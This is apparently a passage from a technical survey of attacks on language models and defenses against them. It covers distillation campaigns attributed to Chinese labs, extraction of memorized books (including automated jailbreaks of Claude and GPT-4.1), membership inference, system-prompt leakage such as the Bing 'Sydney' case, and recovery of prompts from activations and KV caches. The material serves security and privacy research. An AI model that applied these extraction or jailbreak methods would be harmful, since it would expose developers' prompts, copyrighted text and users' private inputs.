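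The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claims in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies and say that distillation is the core of these companies' development, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies may have intelligence that the AI companies lack. But they base their claim that distillation is the core on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a large number of queries doesn't show how much those queries contributed to a finished model.

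Some of the advisory's details are also wrong or badly worded. It lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* dates R1's release to January 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have merged several versions into one list, but even R1's update came out in May 2025, before GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used. For Moonshot, the agencies include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

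Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

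Xia's argument is weaker than it sounds. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives July 1 as roughly the date when customers regained access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls, so some people had used the model before then. Developers can also add distilled data late, in a fine-tuning stage that takes much less time than the original training. Still, the short interval makes it unlikely that Fable supplied most of K3's abilities.

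In an interview reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its gains to a new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticized K3 but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to the same article. But a company can train a new architecture on a rival's answers, so Huang's reply doesn't rule out some copying.

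China's government also rejected the accusation and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Independent researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of public evidence. Fudan University (2026) had objected in May that American companies were treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft.

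Anthropic, one of the accusers, competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to have its records checked, but not to dismiss them. The evidence that people linked to these companies collected answers on a large scale seems strong, but the evidence for how much those answers improved particular models is much weaker.

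### How much a copy gains

Properly measuring the gain from distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the original models nor the data, and that runs of this size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding, which may be because those skills are easier to distill or because developers worked hardest on skills that customers pay for.

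CNAS relies partly on a comparison of data volumes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS claims that even a third of this would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%. If these were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

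There is some direct evidence that distillation works. Epoch AI found that it improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks, though CNAS calls these measurements limited. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

In controlled experiments on small models, a copy can perform much worse than its teacher. Allouah and colleagues trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on the written reasoning of a teacher with 7 billion. On GSM8K, the teacher answered 87% of questions correctly and the student 57%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the teacher scored 62% and the student 15%. A large company would start with a much stronger student and far more data, so its copies could come much closer to the teacher's performance.

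### Telling copying from ordinary use

In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt from these campaigns, the attacker asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send the same prompt. The purpose becomes clear only when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

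Repetition alone is weak evidence of copying, because an online shop's chatbot also sends thousands of similar requests, each with the same system prompt. Providers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. CNAS sorts it into what the prompts ask for, who holds and pays for the account, where the traffic comes from and how the customer behaves over time. One warning sign is a customer who quickly switches to each new model. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who grade the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial data.

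People who copy a model mix their traffic with other people's. Customers in China, where Anthropic does not sell access, can reach Claude through resellers that run large numbers of accounts. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the users, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because some sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers.

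This trade almost completely defeats detection based on request patterns. The people who wrote the prompts wanted help with their work, and their conversations became training data only through the later sale, so even a perfect test of a prompt's purpose would find nothing wrong. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts.

Developers can also miss copying that happens through cloud companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. That promise protects customers' confidential data, and removing it to catch copying would expose every customer's data.

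Detection mistakes also harm honest customers. If 1,000 of a service's million business accounts are copying the model, a detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers. A provider could ask every flagged customer to verify their identity, as Anthropic does when it sees signs of abuse, but banning them all would be hard to justify. Identity checks don't stop determined resellers, though. Uren describes agents who travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person.

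Stronger protection of one model may also lead attackers to copy other models instead. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives copiers of some of the most useful training data, but it also hides that reasoning from people who want to check how the model reached an answer. A summary gives both groups part of this information. When Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries that commercial models provide, the students still gained some of the teacher's ability. They also cite Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and final answers.

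The encrypted reasoning that Moonshot exploited helps developers by letting a model continue its earlier line of thought in the next request without showing it to the customer. OpenAI has fixed the bug that let users decrypt it in a different conversation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a conversation. This restriction also affects honest developers, who might have good reasons to shorten an old message or replace a tool halfway through a long task.

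### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the answers so that they teach a student less. One method, called product of experts, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker "proxy" model that stands in for the student:

new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−*γ*) × (proxy's probability)^*γ*

Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to the right token and 10% to a wrong one, while the proxy assigns 50% to each. With *γ* at 0.5, the defense lowers the right token's probability to 75%. The defense therefore reduces the teacher's advantage over the proxy, and that advantage is why customers pay for the teacher.

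Allouah and colleagues compared this method with antidistillation sampling, an earlier defense that uses estimated gradients to avoid the tokens a proxy student would learn most from. They tested both against a passive student, which treats all the answers alike, and an adaptive one, which gives more weight to the answers that help it most.

| Problems and defense | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
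|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Both defenses look strong against the passive student. On GSM8K with the adaptive student, however, they reduce the accuracy customers get by five or six points and the copy's accuracy by only five to seven. Even the adaptive student was a fairly weak attacker, since it only reweighted answers it already had and could not choose new questions.

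Antidistillation sampling also made some answers hard to read. The reply to the question about the plane was mostly the word "raid" and repetitions of the question. The method was easy to misconfigure, too. When the researchers switched to a smaller proxy without adjusting the strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%.

Another defense rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that with this method, a student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. But Allouah and colleagues found that, in the published training data, the rewriting had cut the median explanation from 240 words to two. A customer would get the right answer with almost no explanation, much as if the provider had hidden the reasoning.

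Simply telling the teacher to write in obscure, technical language had almost no effect, and students stayed within 3% of their usual accuracy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) revisits the idea with several other writing styles and no separate rewriting model, so the defense would need much less compute. Results like these are hard to compare because researchers assume different attackers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) identifies the immediate obstacle as the lack of a shared way to specify the attacker's strength.

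The American agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers. Most customers would keep the normal service, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. In the example with a million accounts, 9,990 customers would be wrongly suspected. A business that relied on those answers for medical or financial work could be harmed, so openly refusing to serve suspected copiers seems fairer.

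### Watermarks

A watermark may help to prove copying later, though it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently after each token, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Ordinary text would contain about 500 favoured tokens in every 1,000. If a watermarked model produces 600, that is more than six standard deviations above the expected number, far too many to be chance. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference, and the provider can test the student's answers for it.

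Watermarking slightly distorts the choice of words for ordinary users, which matters most where only one wording is correct, as in code. A copier can weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Watermarks could still help in disputes such as the one over Kimi K3, because an independent tester with the key could examine the suspected copy directly instead of relying on a rival company's account of its traffic.

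## Training data and hidden instructions that appear in answers

Some attackers want particular pieces of text from a model rather than its abilities, such as a document the developer trained it on or the instructions an application sends with each request. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that the weights store statistical relationships learned from the training data. The model doesn't contain its training documents as files, but for some texts these relationships are strong enough for it to reproduce them almost word for word.

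Four attacks on this kind of information are easy to confuse:

| Attack | What the attacker wants to know | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | What did a training text say, word for word? | Weights |
| Membership inference | Did the developer train on this record? | Weights |
| Model inversion | What does a typical record of this kind look like? | Weights |
| System prompt extraction | What instructions come before the user's message? | Context |

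A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but removing a text from the weights takes further training. Nobody can take back weights that the public has already downloaded.

### Extracting memorized text

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means. It counts the text as extracted only if a user deliberately gets the model to generate that copy. A model can therefore have memorized a text that nobody has managed to extract.

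The usual test splits a training text into a prefix and a target, often of 50 tokens each (about 38 words). The tester sends the prefix and checks whether the model continues with the target. The probability of this on a single try is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens:

*p* = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

If the model gives each token of the target a probability of 99%, the target appears on about 61% of tries, compared with only about 1% when the probability is 91% per token.

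An attacker can keep trying, however. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing the target at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, ten tries give a 10% chance, 100 tries give 63% and 300 tries give 95%.

A match doesn't always mean that the model memorized the text. Any good chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked, and a capable model can guess the end of a common phrase. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore compare training texts with similar texts written after training ended. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. With ten-token targets, it correctly completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been guesswork. Longer matches are much stronger evidence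 of memorization, since the rates with 50-token targets were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

### Books recovered from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that tries many variations of a request. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

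| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These figures are conservative because they count only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. The procedure failed, as it should have, on a novel published after the models were trained.

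The researchers mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized heavily, so the results don't show that most books are this exposed. Even with these books, most runs recovered 10% or less. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. All four models are now several generations old.

Attackers can also extract training data through fine-tuning services. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. The researchers report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken passages of over 460 words.

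*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. The figure counts every run of five matching words, pooled from 100 answers per excerpt, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words. The summaries in the prompts also supplied names, events and phrases from the books, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging its prompt. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. The result was scattered fragments that a reader could put in order only with the original book.

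Cooper also worked on the four-model study, which uses a rival measure, but readers can check these objections against the published method. The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports the objection about length. For authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more.

Liu and colleagues checked for chance matches by comparing answers about one book with the text of an unrelated book. The average score was 11%, compared with 49% in the tests on other authors, so common phrases can't explain most of the effect. But the check doesn't rule out leaks from the summaries, because they described a different book from the one used for comparison. Testing books published after the models' training, as Cooper asked, would have ruled out such leaks.

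The evidence is much stronger for some individual books. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a plot summary could plausibly explain. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out large amounts of memorized text, though probably less than the headline figure suggests.

### Why a low extraction rate is not a limit

GPT-4.1 scored only 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted from the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered text that the original procedure had missed.

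Training a model to behave as an assistant can also hide memorized text without removing it. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that the one without assistant training reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. By their five-word measure, it covered as much as 92% of a book, while the assistant version covered 10% to 25%. After fine-tuning on Murakami's work, the assistant version covered 50% to 80%. The five-word measure inflates all of these percentages, but that doesn't explain the drop with assistant training or the rise after fine-tuning.

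How much training data a model appears to reproduce also depends on what counts as a match. The most common test has the model pick its most likely token at every step, which gives only one answer per prefix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that fails this test on LLaMA 13B because the answer differs slightly from the book. A user who samples tokens at random would still get the exact passage about one time in seven. Three near-exact versions together have a probability of at least 36%. On Wikipedia passages, counting near-exact matches raised the share that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.4% to 2.6%.

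A test can also find memorized text that no attacker could realistically obtain. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was significantly more probable under Llama 3.1 70B than comparable new prose. An attacker making 100,000 tries per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the remaining passages would take around 10²¹ tries.

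The gap between these two percentages could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if users can extract the work easily. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, whether or not anyone extracts it. On that view, safeguards against extraction would not change what the model contains.

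### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, since training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. But some texts are easy for any model to predict. A nursery rhyme might have a low loss because it resembles many other texts, so the test would wrongly flag it as training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's many false positives to this.

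The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for how easy the record is. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and measures the loss of each. The test statistic is

Λ = (probability density of the target's loss among models trained with the record) ÷ (the same density among models trained without it)

Suppose the target model's loss on the record is 2.0. Reference models trained with the record have an average loss of 2.1 on it, and those trained without it average 2.6. If the losses in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, Λ is about 79, which is strong evidence that the developer trained the target on the record.

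For language models, the two groups usually overlap much more. These models train on billions of tokens, often in a single pass, so a single record has little effect. If the averages were 2.50 and 2.55 and the target's loss were 2.45, Λ would be only about 1.1.

Researchers often report an attack's results as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) that several studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on language models. Those studies compared text from before a model's training cutoff, which they treated as training data, with later text. Newer text mentions different events and people, so an attack could get a high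 AUC by detecting when a text was written. In tests without this difference in dates, such attacks often barely beat guessing.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether stronger attacks would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. Under normal training conditions, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's AUC was 0.553. Training a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times raised its AUC to 0.797.

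LiRA did better on the records it scored highest. In one test, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring records came from the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The model therefore leaks some information about its training data, but a high score would be poor evidence that any single record was included. The researchers couldn't extract any of the 713 in practice, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to detect that a developer used a text without being able to recover it.

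Their attack is also far beyond what an ordinary customer could carry out, because it requires training many models on similar data and calculating a loss that customers can't compute if the API withholds log-probabilities. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results became much less reliable when the target model was well trained against overfitting and only a minority of the candidate records were members. LiRA's scores were still useful for ranking records by risk.

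### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that is especially typical of a class, according to the model's scores, rather than starting with a record. For an image classifier, they might start with a grey image and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the score for that class, using gradients computed from the weights or estimated from queries.

Suppose a simple classifier stores the average of each person's training photos and scores a new photo higher the closer it is to that average. An attacker who finds the highest-scoring image for a person has recovered the average. If one pixel had brightness values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in three photos of that person, the attacker would recover 0.5, which matches none of them. If the developer used only one photo of the person, the attacker would recover it exactly.

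Deep networks don't store averages like this, so inversion usually gives a rougher result. The privacy risk depends on what a class represents. A typical image for "cat" reveals little about any particular cat, but if the class is a named employee in a face recognition system, the image may show what that employee looks like.

### System prompts

A system prompt reaches the model as ordinary text, so the model can repeat it. *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure* (chichi0513, 2026) recounts how the Stanford student Kevin Liu used a direct prompt injection in February 2023 to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name.

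Recovery rates vary greatly with the application. In *Day 10｜System Prompt Leakage*, misantropia (2026) tried seven requests on a homemade medical chatbot, and all seven revealed its instructions. This is weak evidence about commercial products because the test was tiny and the chatbot had not been instructed to keep its instructions private.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test of a company's support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never leaked its system prompt, but it revealed other hidden parts of its context, including retrieved documents, details of its tool calls and the output of its safety classifier. Protecting the system prompt alone therefore doesn't keep the rest of the context hidden.

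*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that reconstruct a prompt from its effects on ordinary answers, so the model doesn't have to repeat any of it. The reconstructed prompt may use different words but make a model behave in much the same way, which would be enough for a competitor who wants to copy an application.

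Telling a model to keep its prompt secret may help, but it relies on the model following that instruction every time. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026) points out that the model can still read text hidden from the user's screen. Developers should therefore leave passwords and access keys out of prompts. An online shop, for example, could put a secret discount code in its chatbot's prompt and tell the model to give it only to customers with a late order. It would be safer to have ordinary software check the order and apply the discount, because the model would then have no code to reveal.

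A leaked system prompt can cause trouble even if it contains no password. An attacker who knows what a chatbot has been told to refuse can plan around those rules. The instructions can also embarrass a company, as in the case Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*. Developers would do well to write system prompts as if someone will eventually publish them.

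### What the main defenses guarantee

Models memorize a text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, so developers often remove duplicates. This removes only the kinds of copies they search for. A search for identical documents will miss a second edition of a book, or a famous paragraph quoted in hundreds of reviews. Even without duplicates, a model can still memorize a text that occurs once.

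Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about individual records. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record, and let *S* be any set of possible trained models. A training method is differentially private if, for all such choices,

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. To achieve this privacy, developers usually limit how much each example can contribute to the gradient and add random noise to the total. The noise tends to make the model less accurate.

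With *ε* at 1 and *δ* small enough to ignore, including a record in the training data makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. This protects a random nine-digit account number well. An attacker with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the number from a model trained without the record would have less than a three-in-a-billion chance from a model trained with it.

The same guarantee gives little protection to a famous passage. If a model would produce the passage on 1% of tries without a particular document in its training data, differential privacy allows up to 2.7% with the document included, and an attacker could easily get the passage either way. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) conclude that neither differential privacy nor weak membership inference results limit extraction. Duplicates weaken the guarantee further, because *ε* grows in proportion to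 the number of records that contain the text. With ten copies, the factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000.

They propose measuring protection by the number of queries an attacker needs. A service meets their standard at level *b* if any attacker who can only send prompts would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain a protected sequence of a given length. Level 20 requires about a million queries. A passage that appears on 1% of tries takes 100 queries on average to obtain, so a service that leaked it would not reach level 7. This measure is closer to what a copyright owner would want to know.

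An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks matches. At best, it guarantees that users won't receive a listed text in a form the filter recognizes. Small changes to the wording can get past an exact comparison. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Google's filter stopped some of Gemini's answers, but the researchers still recovered more than three quarters of the *Harry Potter* book. El Yadini recommends output filtering for hidden context as well, because checking only the user's questions had failed to stop the leak.

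Of these three defenses, only filters can protect a system prompt, because the other two change how the model is trained. But a filter is separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

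## Activations, embeddings and caches

Because a network's activations depend on its input, anyone who obtains them may be able to work out what the input was. Activations normally stay inside the server, but several common arrangements send them, or values computed from them, somewhere else:

| Arrangement | What leaves | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A phone runs the first layers and a server runs the rest | One layer's activations for every token | The server's operator |
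| Several companies' machines each run some of the layers | The same | The operator of each machine |
| An outside auditor monitors the model for errors or unsafe behaviour | The same | The auditor |
| An embedding service turns texts into lists of numbers for searching | One list per text | Anyone who copies the database |
| A provider moves KV caches between servers or into storage | Keys and values for every token | The storage operator or an intruder |
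| An API returns log-probabilities | The highest scores for each output token | The caller |

The first arrangement, split inference, appeals to people who care about privacy because the user's text never leaves the phone. But the text stays private only if the server's operator can't recover it from the activations. Researchers call this kind of recovery inversion.

### Trying tokens until the activations match

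In a standard language model, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who has the model's weights and one layer's activations for every position can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each activation is a single number, and the attacker has intercepted the activations 0.8 and 0.1 for a two-word prompt. They run the model on each possible first word and get 0.3 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "fish", so the prompt begins with "dog". They then run "dog cat", "dog dog" and "dog fish" to find which one gives 0.1 at the second position. A prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* takes at most *T* × *V* attempts.

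*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind, SIPIT, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt in tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in 4 bits, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Each prompt took about two minutes on Mistral and nine on Llama.

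### Why a unique answer can be hard to find

Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that, in a model trained from random weights for a finite number of steps, the probability that two given prompts produce exactly the same activations at the last position is zero. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent. In tests on six models, they made about five billion comparisons between prompts and found no match.

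The proof shows that only one prompt fits the activations, but it doesn't provide a quick way to find that prompt. SIPIT is fast because the attacker can use the activations at each position to confirm one token before moving on to the next. With only the last position's activations, the attacker would have to guess the whole prompt at once. For ten tokens from Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000, that could take up to about 10⁴⁵ guesses, compared with at most 320,000 for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can find a way to invert it.

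The proof also doesn't guarantee that the activations differ by much. If two candidate words give 0.80 and 0.82, an error of more than 0.01 in the intercepted number could make the attacker choose the wrong one. SIPIT is guaranteed to work only if the error is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of sampled prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, which suggests that the same amount of noise would make prompts harder to recover from early layers.

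The proof doesn't cover rounding, which could make two different states identical. In practice, storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits produced no identical states and increased the smallest distance between states in the final layer. Rounding also does little to stop an attacker who has the same rounded weights, because they can compute the same activations.

The time inversion takes depends heavily on the search method. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used gradients to adjust a list of numbers representing the unknown token, and picked a real token only at the end. On GPT-2, this recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly and took about 15 seconds per token. Doubling the maximum number of steps and checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised the rate to 97.5%, but took 27.5 seconds per token. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token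 and made no errors.

The slower method shows that attackers can find where a recovery went wrong without having the original text. After a wrong token, the recomputed activations no longer match the intercepted ones, and the mismatch grows to about ten billion times its usual size.

### Deep layers and trained decoders

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations from deep layers are safer because they represent more abstract information. The attack on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, used the model's weights to search for input vectors that would produce the observed activations, then picked the nearest real tokens. The table shows results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Token F1 falls when the attack misses tokens or adds wrong ones.

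| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 48% | 83% |
| 16 | 32% | 69% |
| 24 | 27% | 75% |
| 32 | 4% | 56% |

Exact recovery is much less likely from deeper layers, but an attacker can learn a lot from an inexact copy. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 87%. Many errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a token F1 of 88% on mental health questions, but it needed seven times as much time and ten times as much memory as on the smaller model.

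An attacker without the weights can train a decoder instead. An auditor, for instance, might be able to submit their own texts, record the resulting activations and train a second model to translate activations into text. Against Llama 3.1 8B, such a decoder recovered 61% of short prompts without error when the prompts resembled its training data. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, its token F1 was 91% on mental health questions but only 60% on coding problems, which were less like the general instructions it had trained on. A decoder works best on text like its training data, while searching, which needs the weights, works on any subject.

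### What a KV cache contains

Some providers use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, so they must send the KV cache from the first group to the second. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shadow in the Cache* that providers almost always leave these caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service. Even a service that uses secure hardware to hide prompts from the cloud operator may keep the cache outside that hardware, where the operator can read it.

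In the first layer, the model computes keys and values by multiplying each token's input vector by weight matrices. An attacker who has those weights can sometimes reverse the multiplication and recover the token. Many newer models use smaller matrices that don't allow this, because different input vectors can produce the same output. For example, if a layer stored only the sum of two numbers, a 5 could have come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. Direct reversal failed on three of the five models for which Luo and colleagues had the exact weights.

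The search worked on all five models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Once calibrated on known inputs, it recovered real chat prompts almost perfectly from a single layer's cache, whether that layer was the first, middle or last. The researchers also attacked a fine-tuned model using only the weights of the public model it was based on. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the recovered prompts scored 0.89 from the first layer, 0.26 from the middle and 0.76 from the last. Weights from a separately trained model were useless, with scores below 0.1. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore can't rely on keeping its fine-tuned weights secret to protect its caches.

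An attacker who has the cache for every layer can also load it into the model and prompt the model to repeat the text. This is much quicker but less accurate, with an average score of 0.58.

A cached passage can reveal text that came before it, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a test with 100 names, each placed before a passage. The researchers saved only the passage's part of the cache and reused it to answer a question. The model produced the name in 35 cases, and never when they built the cache without the name. Removing the private text's part of the cache is therefore not enough to protect that text. It is safer to compute the shared passage without the private text.

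Attackers may also try to change a cache. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes an attack that triggers hidden behaviour by flipping a single bit of a cached value. When several requests share a block of cache, a flipped bit can affect all of them. Most flips change the answers but leave them coherent, so the fault is hard to notice. *BlockJack* (2026) corrupts the table that records where each request's cache is stored, so that one user's request reads another user's block and the answer contains the other user's private details. *HijackKV* (2026) attacks systems that reuse cached passages in new positions, and finds them vulnerable even when they recompute part of the cache.

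These attacks need access to the cache or a way to cause memory faults, but an attacker can detect shared caches from response times without either, as the next section describes.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The online shop could use embeddings to find the help page closest to a customer's question. Recovering the text from an embedding is harder than recovering it from activations because an embedding contains less information. One layer of Llama 3 8B produces 81,920 numbers for a 20-token message, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers for a text of any length.

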